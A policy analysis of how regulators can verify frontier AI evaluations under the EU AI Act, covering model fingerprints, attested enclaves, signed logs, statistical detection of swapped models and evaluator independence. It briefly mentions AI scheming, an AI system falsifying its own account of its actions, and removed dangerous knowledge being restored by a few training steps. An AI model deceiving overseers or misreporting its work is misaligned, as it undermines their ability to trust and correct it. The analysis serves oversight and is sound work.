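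Providers could also choose which version to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let them test several private variants at once without having to publish them all, and that Meta had done so just before the Llama 4 release. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), one company tested 27 variants and published the best score. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

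### What an evaluator has to trace

Provenance is the documented origin and history of everything used to produce a result. For the model, it covers the weights, system prompt, safeguards and tools. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires a Model Report to describe the versions on the market or in use, explain how their risks and safeguards differ, and include the system prompt.

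The tested version does not always have to be the one on the market. The Code's risk assessments cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A capability test may need a helpful-only version that customers never get. In that case, the evaluator needs evidence of how the two versions relate, for example that the company made both from the same weights and added safety training to only one.

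The main question about the data is whether the model was trained on the test questions. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of this contamination. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of it in roughly half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it inflates scores more in larger models. A company can describe its training data and let the AI Office search that data for test questions, but the search proves little if the company left some of the data out. It is easier to show that a model was trained on certain data than to show that it wasn't. Using new test questions avoids much of the problem.

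The evaluator needs to know who held the logs between the test and the report, and whether that person could have changed them.

### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts of an AI system. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that includes digital fingerprints of the model, the surrounding software and the output, as well as the source of the training data and the settings and chip the model ran on. An evaluator could compare the list from the test with the list for the product to find differences, such as a web browser the provider had added.

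Radanliev and colleagues warn that attackers can forge unsigned lists, and that different programs often produce different lists for the same software. They report that their own system reproduced 98.7 percent of results faithfully, but they tested it in a simulated research setting with a small model for predicting cancer outcomes. This is weak evidence about how it would perform with a large language model spread across thousands of chips. A signature proves only who made the list, so a company can still sign one that leaves out a dataset.

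### From the company's word to technical proof

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to replace some of this trust with technical proof. A full protocol along these lines would have five steps:

1. The provider records a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The provider loads the model into protected hardware, and the evaluator loads the test.
3. The hardware signs a statement of what ran.
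4. The evaluator signs the logs and gives an outsider a fingerprint of them.
5. Someone later compares the model that customers get with the tested one.

### Fingerprinting the weights

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. One such formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. The code doesn't reveal the weights, so a provider can publish it.

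The provider should record the code before the test, so that it can't choose a version afterwards. The record should cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public, signed list of approved fingerprints for the model, the prompt template, the scoring rules and the software that runs the model. For a safeguard test, the list should also include the filters.

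Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but they guarantee nothing about the model's behavior, including its safety. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) makes this point about all software. A mismatch also doesn't show that two models behave differently. If a provider stores the weights less precisely to save memory, the fingerprint changes even though most answers may stay the same.

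Schnabl and colleagues have a partial solution for such related versions. Protected hardware compresses the original model and signs the fingerprints of both versions, which proves that the compressed copy came from the original. They suggest that the same method could cover further training, so that a provider could prove that a helpful-only version and the product came from the same weights.

### Running the test in protected hardware

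A secure enclave encrypts what it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip contains a secret key from the factory. When the enclave starts, the chip computes fingerprints of the software inside and signs them with a key derived from that secret, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the ones she expected. She also sends a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, which stops anyone from reusing an old one.

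On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in which Google tried this with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model ran in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with questions on subjects such as weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions, so the pilot provided much of the mutual privacy that Bucknall and colleagues wanted. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

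The pilot is weaker evidence of which model ran. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so it had an interest in the result. The technical report doesn't describe any comparison between the model in the enclave and the one Google sells.

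Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to break the protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which attackers put a device between the memory and its slot to extract secrets. If they get the attestation key, they can forge attestations, and *πCreds* (2026) concludes that this "completely invalidates" the guarantee. Data centre security makes such attacks harder for outsiders, but not for a provider that owns the data centre. An evaluator with serious doubts about a provider should ask to run the test on a third party's machines.

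Even the best attestation covers only the runs that the evaluator hears about, so, as Imamura points out, a developer can run many attested audits and disclose only the favorable ones. A company with genuine attestations could still test 27 variants and publish one score, as happened on LMArena. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the test and the model's fingerprint in advance and requiring the provider to disclose every run.

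### What protected hardware costs

Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave on an ordinary processor. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an unprotected graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens per second against 202 on the chip, so a 100,000-token attempt at a task would take 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and they also gave it less room for input. It answered 51.4 percent of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. The enclave proved which model ran, but that model did worse than the one a customer would probably use.

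Graphics chips with built-in protection have removed most of this slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of speed on Nvidia's H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a much larger overhead of 35.0 to 62.8 percent on the newer H200, though the two studies used different set-ups. Much of the slowdown comes from moving data in and out of the protected chip, so it shrinks when the chip handles more work at once. After tuning, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Attestation adds little overhead, because the enclave can compute the fingerprint of the weights once at start-up and reuse it for every answer, as *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes.

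Even a 60 percent overhead would be acceptable for an important test. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Model size is another obstacle, since their pilot used a single H100 and the largest models need many chips working together. They name running across many chips as their next milestone.

### Signing the logs

An attestation shows what ran, but the report depends on what someone wrote down about the run. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it without anyone noticing. They wrote the scale for audits of AI agents, but it works for model evaluations too:

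| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | The AI system |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The provider, or whoever runs the machines |
| 2 | Signed logs, with a fingerprint held by an outside witness | A provider that invents a record before signing it |
| 3 | Records produced inside attested hardware | Someone who has broken the hardware or its keys |

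An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate what percentage of faults audits at different grades would catch, but they assumed the numbers behind those estimates, so the grading scale is more useful than the percentages.

Much of the evidence under the Code is at grade 1. For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company picks the samples from its own logs, and the AI Office can't easily tell whether it chose them at random. The Act's logging rules in Article 12 don't help, because they cover only high-risk systems and, as Ghanem and Al-Bander note, don't require logs that reveal tampering.

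Moving to grade 2 takes little work. The company computes a fingerprint of every record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single code represents the whole log. It gives that code to the AI Office on the day of the test. Months later, the office can ask for records 12, 340 and 871, and the company can prove that each was in the original log without showing the rest. The same method would protect a company when the Commission forbids it to log a test. If the Commission immediately gave the company a fingerprint of the Commission's log, the company could later check that nobody had edited the evidence.

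A log can be authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm that fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. Those fingerprints were correct but covered only part of each page. A log of a long hacking test could stop in the same way just before the model breaks in. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the recording finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

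### Comparing the product with the tested model

Even after an evaluation, a provider could sell a different model from the one tested. Ordinary testing won't rule this out, because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out, a red team can find dangerous behavior without learning whether the model is the expected checkpoint. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the product itself in an enclave that would attach a signed statement to each answer that it came from the audited model. Until providers do that, outsiders have to rely on statistical evidence.

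*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for a provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and feeds each reply to her own copy of the model that the provider claims to be using. For every word, she calculates how surprising it is to that copy (*s*), how much surprise the copy expected on average at that point (*H*) and the variance of that surprise (*σ*²). She then adds these up over the reply:

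*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²)

A reply that the claimed model wrote should score near 0, and a score above 3 is suspicious. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts the temperature in her calculation until the scores centre on 0. She then counts the replies still above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

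The researchers tried the method on 26 services that they judged to be honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for any of them. The table shows how often the method caught a provider that replaced one reply in ten from the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
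| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Another company's model | 100% | 100% |

Two older methods detected nothing under comparable conditions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which presents one of them, also recommends making audit prompts look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise them and send them to the advertised model.

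Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. The AI Office could therefore afford to check a service every week, although larger models would cost more. But with weekly checks and a false-alarm rate of 6.9 percent, an honest provider would face three or four false alarms a year. If the office acted only after two alarms in a row, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 0.5 percent, but the chance of catching a cheating provider would also fall, from 69 percent to 48 percent in one of the cases above. The office would therefore have good reason to question a provider after an alarm, but little reason to fine it.

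The method has three weaknesses for checking compliance with the Act. It is worst at telling a model from its previous release, and a provider that tests one checkpoint and sells another would be making a similarly small change. The auditor also needs the weights of the claimed model. For a closed model, the Commission would have to demand them or the provider would have to run the comparison in an enclave. Finally, the method is designed to ignore differences in system prompts, because honest providers use different ones, so a company could remove a safety instruction after the test and still pass the audit.

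The study also replaced at most a quarter of the replies, but a company that sells a different version from the one tested replaces all of them. Because the method discounts anything that shifts all replies together, it might miss a complete switch to a closely related model.

### When a changed model needs new tests

Companies often have good reasons to fix bugs in a model, add tools to it or train it further after testing it. Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of what can undermine the case include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident and better test methods. The signatory must also state in the report which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case.

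If the company changes the model deliberately and the change triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the update before it releases the new version. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and possible uses have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month; or
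- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

Providers argue that constant retesting is unworkable. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected that six-monthly assessments were "not risk-based" and would take safety engineers away from research to write redundant documents. It wanted companies to update Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risks. The length of an external evaluation, about 20 business days, supports part of this argument. If a company changed its model every month and repeated the whole evaluation each time, the results would arrive just as the next version was due.

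But the final Code doesn't require a full repeat after every change. Companies need not redo assessments that are still appropriate, and a trivial change doesn't trigger an update. If findings lapse only when their assumptions fail, as Brundage and colleagues propose, the company has to redo just the findings that a change affects. For example:

| Change | Weights' fingerprint | Sensible tests |
|---|---|---|
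| New chips or serving software | Same | A few old tasks, to compare scores |
| New system prompt or filter | Same | Safeguard tests |
| New tool, or more computing per answer | Same | Capability tests that use it |
| Compressed weights | Different | Short capability and safeguard tests |
| Further training | Different | Short tests for every risk, then full tests where scores move |

Fingerprints would help honest providers, who could prove that they had not changed the weights and skip the tests that depend only on them. But fingerprints can't show how much a change matters, and even a brief update can have a large effect. Che and colleagues restored dangerous knowledge that had been removed from a model with only 16 training steps.

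A company might also make ten small updates, judge each one immaterial and end up with a very different model. To prevent this, it should compare each new version with the last one that went through full testing, not with the previous month's version. The six-monthly update offers some protection, but it applies only to a company's most capable models, and the company itself decides whether a change is material. The Code's list of what a Model Report must say about versions does not include fingerprints. If companies had to register one for every version they sell, the AI Office could at least see how many times the weights had changed since the last report and ask why nobody had retested the model.

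## Who counts as independent and qualified

Fingerprints and signed logs can show which model an evaluator tested and how it behaved, but not whether she chose a hard enough test or would have reported a result that embarrassed the company. A regulator therefore also has to ask who has power over the evaluator and how good she is at the work.

### Independence and competence

An evaluator's independence depends on who owns, pays and manages it, and on who decides what it may publish. Competence is partly knowledge of a subject, such as virology or network security, and partly skill at testing models. An excellent virologist may not realise that a better prompt or a longer run would have improved the model's performance.

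An evaluator can be qualified without being independent, or the reverse. A former employee may know exactly where a company's model is dangerous but hope to be rehired. A university laboratory with no industry ties may give the model poor tools. Both are likely to underestimate the danger, because a lenient or poorly run test won't bring out alarming behavior.

According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the Code requires external evaluators to be independent, have relevant academic or professional expertise, and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

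Even experienced evaluators find security difficult. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A company that hesitates to send its weights to an outside organisation can reasonably cite such incidents.

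### Why skilled evaluators have ties to the companies

People learn to test the most capable models by working with them, which usually means working for a developer or with its permission. Apollo Research, for example, worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training methods meant to prevent scheming before its current assessment of the company. That experience is valuable for the assessment, but it also means Apollo may have to judge the results of methods it helped to test.

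Personal ties are common too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. Gyges credits METR for its candor, but readers still can't tell from the disclosure how far to discount the findings.

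The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the September letter on embedding, also has a longer standard for independence, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines its checklist for gaps. One question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the provider or a direct competitor. An organisation can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left one of those companies last month or has a job offer from it. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still answered no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

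A team can easily fix some of these problems by replacing the person who wants the job, but that doesn't remove its dependence on future access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, which affects the whole organisation even if nobody on its staff has a personal conflict. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 does not solve this problem.

### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

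On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators. It applies to evaluators that companies hire under the Code. In its invitation, the European Commission excluded the scientific panel and the experts it appoints itself, who come under separate rules.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, sets two criteria. To be qualified, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk it is testing for and the skills to assess systemic risks. To be independent, it must be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A provider would have managerial influence, for example, if it held a seat on the evaluator's board, and financial influence if its fees made up most of the evaluator's income.

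Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring system, and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in its written report. It describes the report as its current views, which it may change as the field develops.

The office chose participants for their experience evaluating models or published work on governance. This should make their advice well informed, but some may later be scored under the system they helped shape.

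Which teams the office accepts will depend heavily on how it combines independence and qualification. Suppose it marked each out of ten and took the average. A team with 9 for qualification and 2 for independence would get 5.5, the same as a team with 5 and 6. But great skill does not make up for a strong reason to please the company. A minimum score on each criterion would stop a high score on one from offsetting a very low score on the other, though a high minimum for independence could exclude many of the people who know the models best.

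### Rules for experts the Commission appoints

The Commission's own evaluations already have binding rules, in Articles 3 and 4 of the July implementing regulation. When the European Commission assesses whether an expert is independent, it must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
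- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission.

Experts must also declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must remain independent and maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment.

The provider can submit "reasoned observations" about an expert, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high standard makes it harder for a provider to get an expert removed merely because it expects a bad result. The Commission may also end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

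The Commission has to take past contracts into account, but they do not automatically rule anyone out. Uuk criticised the draft as weaker than the rules at other EU agencies that evaluate products for safety:

| Body | Period | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, for AI evaluations | At least 12 months | Contracts with any provider, which the Commission takes into account |
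| European Medicines Agency | 3 years | Restrictions on experts who have worked for the drug industry, including as consultants |
| European Food Safety Authority | 5 years | Declarations of jobs, investments, research funding and other interests |

Formal contracts are also only one kind of tie. Uuk noted that the draft left out research funding, seats on advisory boards and arrangements for access to computing power. A laboratory that runs its experiments on a company's free computing credits may depend on that company more than a consultant who once sold the company a week's work. The declaration of interests in the final regulation should reveal such ties, since it covers anything people could reasonably see as compromising the expert.

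Because so few people are qualified, Uuk proposed phasing in strict rules on experts' past ties to AI companies. Until August 2028, experts could come directly from those companies if they gave up their current ties. After that, any conflicting relationship with a provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. He also wanted an immediate ban on experts taking a job with any provider for a year after an evaluation. This combination makes sense for a small field because it lets people leave the industry to become evaluators but stops them from using an evaluation to get a job there.

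The final regulation includes declarations of interest and the power to end an appointment, both of which Uuk had requested, but Article 3 contains no ban on later jobs. The regulation requires outside lawyers and technical experts whom a company hires to read the Commission's unredacted file to tell the Commission if they join that company or a competitor within three years after the investigation. Article 3 sets no such duty for the people who tested the model.

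### Choosing from a list or from the scientific panel

Besides using an open call, a standing list or the scientific panel, the Commission can hire experts through public procurement.

According to the European Commission, most of the panel's 60 members work in academia. Members serve renewable two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars them from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission must publish members' names, CVs and declarations of interest, so outsiders can check for conflicts.

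Members sit on the panel in a personal capacity, so it is less clear how the rule on contracts applies to an employer's business. Marius Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo, signed its agreement with OpenAI in November, five months after the Commission appointed the panel. Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, but the rules don't make clear whether a contract between OpenAI and Apollo counts as a contract with Hobbhahn.

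The panel is also better suited to advising than to running large tests. An academic may know which experiment would settle a question but have no engineers to run thousands of attempts at a hacking task. The Commission could ask the panel to design or check the tests and hire an organisation from the list to run them. So far the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its November meeting it was still defining its first work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

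### One firm under both sets of rules

Suppose a security firm earns €2 million a year. Company A pays it €400,000 to test a new model for cyber-attacks, and A's rival, company B, pays it €600,000 a year to test B's models. The firm is good at its job, and neither company owns any of it.

| Question | If A hires the firm under the Code | If the Commission appoints it to test A's model |
|---|---|---|
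| Does A's fee count? | Yes, as possible financial influence | Yes, as a contract with the provider concerned |
| Does B's contract count? | Unclear, because the criterion concerns influence by "the provider" | Yes, as a contract with another provider |
| Who chooses the firm? | A | The Commission |
| Can A object? | It need not hire the firm | Yes, but without a veto |

A could probably hire the firm and defend the choice, since a fifth of the firm's income is a modest share. The Commission should probably turn the firm down, or at least wait until both contracts have ended. But the firm gets half its income from A and B, and would have to give that up to become eligible. Strict rules could therefore split evaluators into those who work for companies and those who work for the regulator, and the second group would get less practice with the newest models.

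B's contract deserves attention in both cases because the firm might be hard on A's model to please B, or go easy on it in the hope of more work from A. Goodfire, one of the four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, raises a similar question. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

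When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the relevant recommendations. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a contract from a rival developer could run the tests while someone else drew the conclusions.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Some of the best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied the private auditors who measure factories' emissions. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a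 central pool and had some of their readings retaken. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered on its own. Checking an AI evaluator's work is harder than repeating a chimney measurement. But an AI evaluator has at least as much opportunity to please a client, because she can choose an easier test without falsifying anything.

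Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no money for its assessment of Anthropic but still needed Anthropic's permission to do the work. Evaluators funded by donations also depend on their donors, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets those donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". It proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start.

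A common fund would weaken the link between a company's fee and its evaluation result. It would help much less if each company could still pick its own evaluator, because lenient evaluators would keep getting the work whoever paid. The Gujarat design suggests that someone other than the company should choose, as the Commission will for some high-risk systems under the Omnibus. For models, the AI Office could draw at random from the evaluators that score well enough on a given risk, and let the company object if it gives reasons. The Code would have to change first, since it leaves the choice to the company.

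An evaluator's independence depends on who controls publication, even when its funding creates no conflict of interest. Although Anthropic made heavy redactions, METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. Companies can grant this right without revealing their secrets, so every evaluation contract could include it.

### How many evaluators there are

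Nobody appears to keep a count of qualified evaluators, but a few figures suggest roughly how many there are. More than 70 organisations took part in the AI Office's workshop on model evaluation in December 2024, according to the European Commission. The office selected 20 for the July 2026 workshop, which had stricter entry criteria. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them named six outside organisations for their new evaluation programmes: Apollo, Goodfire, METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Accenture.

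None of these numbers measures how many organisations are qualified. Some of the 70 may only have wanted to learn about the subject, the July workshop was also open to governance experts who don't test models, and the six are just the ones two companies chose.

Demand is easier to estimate. If each of the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters had in mind released one model a year that needed outside tests for all four named risks, they would need 20 to 60 evaluations a year. At 20 business days each, one team could do about a dozen a year if the work were evenly spread, so five full-time teams could meet even the highest demand in this estimate. But a biology team can't test for loss of control, several companies may release models in the same month, and an embedded assessment like Apollo's can occupy a team for four months. So the shortage is likely to be worst in particular specialties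 and at particular times.

Several proposals aim to increase the supply of qualified evaluators. In interface's *Position Statement*, Soder and Oueslati asked the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme for its network of evaluators, so that companies would feel safer sharing information with them. Uuk suggested training, dedicated funding and a public register of evaluators who have worked with the office. If the office published its scores, it would produce the first official list of evaluators for each risk. A company that claimed it could not find a qualified evaluator would then have to explain why it had not chosen one of those listed.

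## What a test result proves about compliance

A skilled and independent evaluator can test the right model thoroughly and still not know whether its provider has complied with the Act, because the duties concern what the provider does about the model's behaviour. Suppose one company's model breaks into 40 of 50 test networks. The company may still comply if it reports the result, restricts the model and shows that the restrictions work. Another company whose model breaks into none may be in breach if its test was too weak to reflect the state of the art.

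A regulator has to follow a series of decisions to get from a test score to a legal conclusion, and the provider makes most of them.

### From the legal duty to the score

Article 55 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but sets no level of acceptable risk. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each signatory sets its own. The signatory describes how the harm could happen, defines tiers of risk, tests the model and works out which tier it has reached. For the four risks that the Code names, the tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, though signatories can add other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

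Suppose a company claims that its new model gives little help with cyber-attacks. The details here are invented:

| Link | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Act sets no level of acceptable risk |
| Risk | Large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks | The company considers only one kind of attacker |
| Threshold | The risk is unacceptable if the model raises beginners' success rate by 20 percentage points | The limit is too high |
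| Claim | The model gives little help with cyber-attacks | The claim is broader than the test |
| Test | 60 beginners try to break into a practice network, half of them with the model's help | The network is unlike real targets, or the beginners use the model badly |
| Result | 8 of 30 succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it | The scoring is wrong, or the gap is due to chance |
| Remaining doubt | The true gain may be larger than the measured one | The company ignores this when it decides |
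| Legal conclusion | The Commission accepts or rejects the company's case | The Commission has too little evidence to judge |

The measured increase in the success rate was 7 points, which is within the company's own limit. But with only 30 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 28. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 0 and 13 points, and the company could rule out a gain of 20.

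Even the larger study would not support the company's claim, only the narrower one that the model gives beginners little help with this kind of break-in. The Code's definition of the risk covers both making attacks easier for more people and increasing the damage attackers can do, for example by automating the search for security flaws. A study of beginners would not show whether the model helps an experienced criminal attack a thousand companies at once.

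The threshold is harder to check because it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and a company could defend 10 points or 30. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The complaint about disclosure applies more to the public than to the AI Office, because signatories must justify their thresholds to the office and keep track of their key decisions. Those justifications can still be vague, however. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

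### What the provider must put in writing

For models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the provider to describe in detail how it evaluated the model, including the results, criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe adversarial testing by its own staff or outsiders. These requirements apply whether or not the provider signed the Code. Annex XI does not require the provider to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

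A Model Report under the Code does have to explain this. Besides the test results and samples, it must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins used;
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether external evaluators' findings influenced the decision;
- how the company brought out the model's abilities and scored its answers, and how the scores compare with people's, where applicable;
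- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers get the most out of the model;
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had;
- any available reports by the external evaluators.

The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The company can also have its external evaluators describe their access directly to the office, which is useful because the evaluators have no reason to exaggerate how long they had with the model.

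The rule on safety margins could make the most difference in the cyber example. The margin must account for weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If outsiders had tested the company's last three models after release and each time found an effect about 10 points larger than the company had found, the company should treat its 7 points as about 17. That is barely under the limit, even before allowing for the small sample. The AI Office would have a good reason to reject the justification if the Model Report left out this history.

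### What signing the Code establishes

According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The page lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

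A signature proves only that the company has promised to follow the Code, and the company can withdraw it at any time. According to the Code, even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". But signing has advantages. In its guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus enforcement on whether signatories keep their commitments, and might reduce a fine because of commitments they had carried out. Companies that don't sign must explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more demands for access to their models.

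A company can get a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, but not by following the Code. If a standard specified a study with 60 beginners and a limit of 20 points, a company that passed would be presumed to comply with whatever duty the standard covered, and the Commission would have to show why the result was not good enough. Under the Code, the Commission can ask why the company chose 60 people and 20 points, and the company has to justify those choices.

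The Code also creates no legal obligations of its own, as the European Commission confirms in its questions and answers. If a signatory skipped external testing without an exemption, the Commission could not fine it just for breaking the Code. It would have to show a breach of the Act, for example by arguing that the evaluation fell short of the state of the art. The Commission may be patient on this point, since it plans, according to its guidelines, to take into account that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent.

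### Whether a test measures the danger it stands for

A test has construct validity if its score tracks what the test is supposed to measure, which researchers call its construct. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that benchmark scores affect release and purchasing decisions, but that people rarely check what the scores measure. Its example is HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into a single number that readers commonly take as a measure of a model's safety. A model could do well on that average because it refuses rude requests, and still be dangerous in the hands of a hacker.

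*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, separates several questions that people often treat as one. For a cyber benchmark, these would be whether the tasks cover the main ways of attacking a network, whether the scores agree with other hacking tests and differ from general-knowledge scores, and whether the scores predict what happens in real attacks. A test can give the same score every time and still fail on all of these. The survey cites a review in which 27 percent of benchmarks drew at least partly on convenience samples, meaning tasks that were easy to get.

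Many safety benchmarks also ignore how bad the outcome would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent reduce safety to pass or fail rates. The paper recommends multiplying the likelihood of harm by its severity, as engineers do in other fields. In the cyber example, a gain of 7 points would mean 70 more successful break-ins in every 1,000 attempts. The pass rate would be the same whether the targets were small web shops or hospitals, even though break-ins at hospitals would do far more harm.

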